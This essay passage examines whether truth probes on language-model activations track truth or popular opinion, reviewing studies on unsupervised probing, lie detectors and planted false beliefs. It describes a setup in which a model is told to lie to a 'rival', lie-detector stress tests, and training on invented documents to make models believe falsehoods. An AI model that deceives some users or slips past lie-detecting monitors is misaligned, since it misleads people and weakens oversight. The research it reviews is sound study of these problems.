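Researchers can also test a system with claims that people once believed and later refuted. A system that rejects the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, isn't reporting their opinion, but it might be reporting present opinion. A harder version of the test would remove everything written after the refutation, keep the measurements people had by then, and see whether the system doubts the claim before its sources do. Failure would be hard to interpret, though, since an honest system might also accept the claim if the early evidence was weak.

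### Looking for truth inside a language model

Some researchers have looked for truth in a language model's internal workings instead of its answers. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple program that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If one set of weights gives true statements high scores and false ones low scores, researchers say the model has a truth direction.

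Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No", and had the probe give each answer a probability of being correct, *p⁺* and *p⁻*. They then adjusted the weights to make this quantity small:

*[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²*

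The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. Using this method, called contrast-consistent search, is like interpreting a speaker by the principle of coherence alone, and it has the same weakness. A perfect score stays perfect if "true" and "false" are swapped, so someone still has to say which end of the scale is truth.

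Many other features would also satisfy the condition. A probe would score perfectly if it gave "Yes" a probability of 1 whenever the question had an even number of words, and "No" a probability of 1 otherwise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features satisfy the condition. In their experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find the most prominent feature, which could be the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. In the same year, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements could fail on their negations.

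Newer methods have a similar problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting a model to identify correct solutions to maths problems without labelled solutions. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On politicians' statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

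They also mixed maths solutions with political value judgments. A cautious system should score the value judgments as neither clearly true nor clearly false. But for every method, the maths solutions accounted for less than 60 per cent of the variation in scores, so the methods were roughly as confident about politics as about arithmetic. Bengio's design is different and untested, but it depends on a system expressing uncertainty in cases like these. The result suggests that this won't happen automatically.

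Labels help only if they cover cases where truth differs from the other things a probe might track. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu 2026), a language model received a secret bit, 0 or 1, and was supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to those conversations could be tracking either.

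Jayabahu scored the probes by how often they ranked a case with a secret 1 above a case with a secret 0. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it got almost every comparison backwards. Probes fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on new conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals.

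The experiment was simple in that the prompt stated the secret, and the probes fitted to both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples as those fitted to one. Still, it shows that a perfect score can't tell us which of two labels a probe tracks when the labels never disagree. Conversations with allies are like the 98 per cent of claims on which consensus and truth agree. Jayabahu could correct the probe because he knew the secret in the other conversations too, but nobody has a list of people's true motives.

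Other researchers have begun to create such disagreements deliberately. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gave a model example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. The model then assigned a higher probability to a false answer to the next question than to the true one, so the test would reveal a probe that tracked likelihood rather than truth.

### Does the model's "truth" follow opinion?

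In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) chose 15 historical figures and types, from Thucydides to a 1930s radio engineer. For each one, they wrote 120 true statements that people of the time accepted, 120 false statements that people of the time believed, and 120 false statements that people of the time would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe gave the first group an average score of +0.41, the second −1.10 and the third −0.97.

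The probe was therefore not tracking the opinions of the time. A second probe told the two kinds of false statement apart with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction. This is encouraging, because it suggests that a model can represent what people believed separately from what is true. But people now reject the statements in the experiment, so the truth probe could still be tracking modern opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that the probe might track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

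Some other findings fit the consensus reading better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most examples in their training data. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can recall a fact, and fail when it has to work out intermediate results. The facts a model can recall are mostly ones that many people have written down, so the consensus about them will usually be true.

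*Believe It or Not* (2025) further trained models on invented documents that asserted something false. Truth probes then often classified the falsehood as true, especially in multiple-choice questions. The probes may be tracking what the documents say, or they may be tracking the model's estimate of the truth, which a large amount of forged evidence could have distorted.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalised well across logical transformations, although not every model had a consistent truth direction. This answers part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. But the probes could still be tracking consensus rather than truth, since people who believe a claim usually reject its negation.

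### What an interpreter gains by looking inside

The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful about internal evidence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or aiming to win a game. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". He proposes building a thought logger, a program that would list a system's most important beliefs and goals as they change.

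Chalmers compares interpreting a neural network with radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence, and Lewis allowed his all the physical facts about the speaker, which nobody could collect in practice. But researchers can know nearly everything about a neural network's computations, including its weights, its activations and what it would do in other conditions.

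One of his examples is a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on a square to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. So they had evidence about what normally produced the pattern and what the network used it for. An interpreter who only watched the moves would have had less direct evidence about both.

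But the researchers could interpret the pattern because they could see the board. Chalmers acknowledges that training a probe requires knowing which propositions are true, which is much harder outside artificial settings. He also says that the way a system uses a state often leaves the state's content indeterminate, and that what normally causes a state is a poor guide to abstract concepts such as democracy. Internal states also have to be interpreted, like the poker player's brain in Armstrong and Mindermann's example.

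Even when researchers seem to have found a particular belief, it may not behave like one. Chalmers describes a method that edits a model so that it generates text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advising tourists to fly there. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

Access to the system's internals could still help test the consensus reading, because surveys can measure how popular a claim is even if nobody can measure whether it is true. Researchers could look for activations that track popularity, change them, and see whether the system's estimate of "*x* is true" also changes. If the estimate always followed popularity, regardless of other evidence, that would suggest the consensus reading is right. A smaller change would prove little, since an honest system should treat a claim's popularity as some evidence for it.

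### Who needs to worry?

Arguably, the remaining problem exists only in principle. Nobody proves that their neighbours mean *true* by "true" before believing what they say about someone's motives. People check the claims they can and assume that words work the same way elsewhere, because a meaning that changed wherever measurement became impossible would be needlessly complicated. If a system's answers about rivers and fevers matched measurements even where popular opinion disagreed, the system would deserve the same assumption. If its answers about motives turned out to be popular opinion, relying on them would be no worse than asking people.

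The comparison with neighbours is too generous. We expect neighbours to extend words to new cases as we do because they learned those words as we did. Jayabahu's two probes, however, agreed on all the cases that seemed to matter and then disagreed on others. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has the correct answers, a method's failure may stay "silent" until it does serious harm.

A system that only repeats popular opinion can also be worse than asking people, because its users may count the same opinion twice. In the earlier model of assertions, a claim was 82 per cent likely to be true after one person asserted it. If a system repeated that person's statement and a user mistook the system for a second independent source, the user would become 95 per cent confident with no new evidence.

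Whether the indeterminacy is an obstacle in practice therefore depends on the question. An engineer who uses a system to estimate the lengths of bridges can test it on a few hundred bridges and ignore the indeterminacy. A company that uses it to decide whether a chatbot is manipulating lonely people has a harder problem, because most people may misjudge those particular conversations, and any measurement of the harm will probably come too late.
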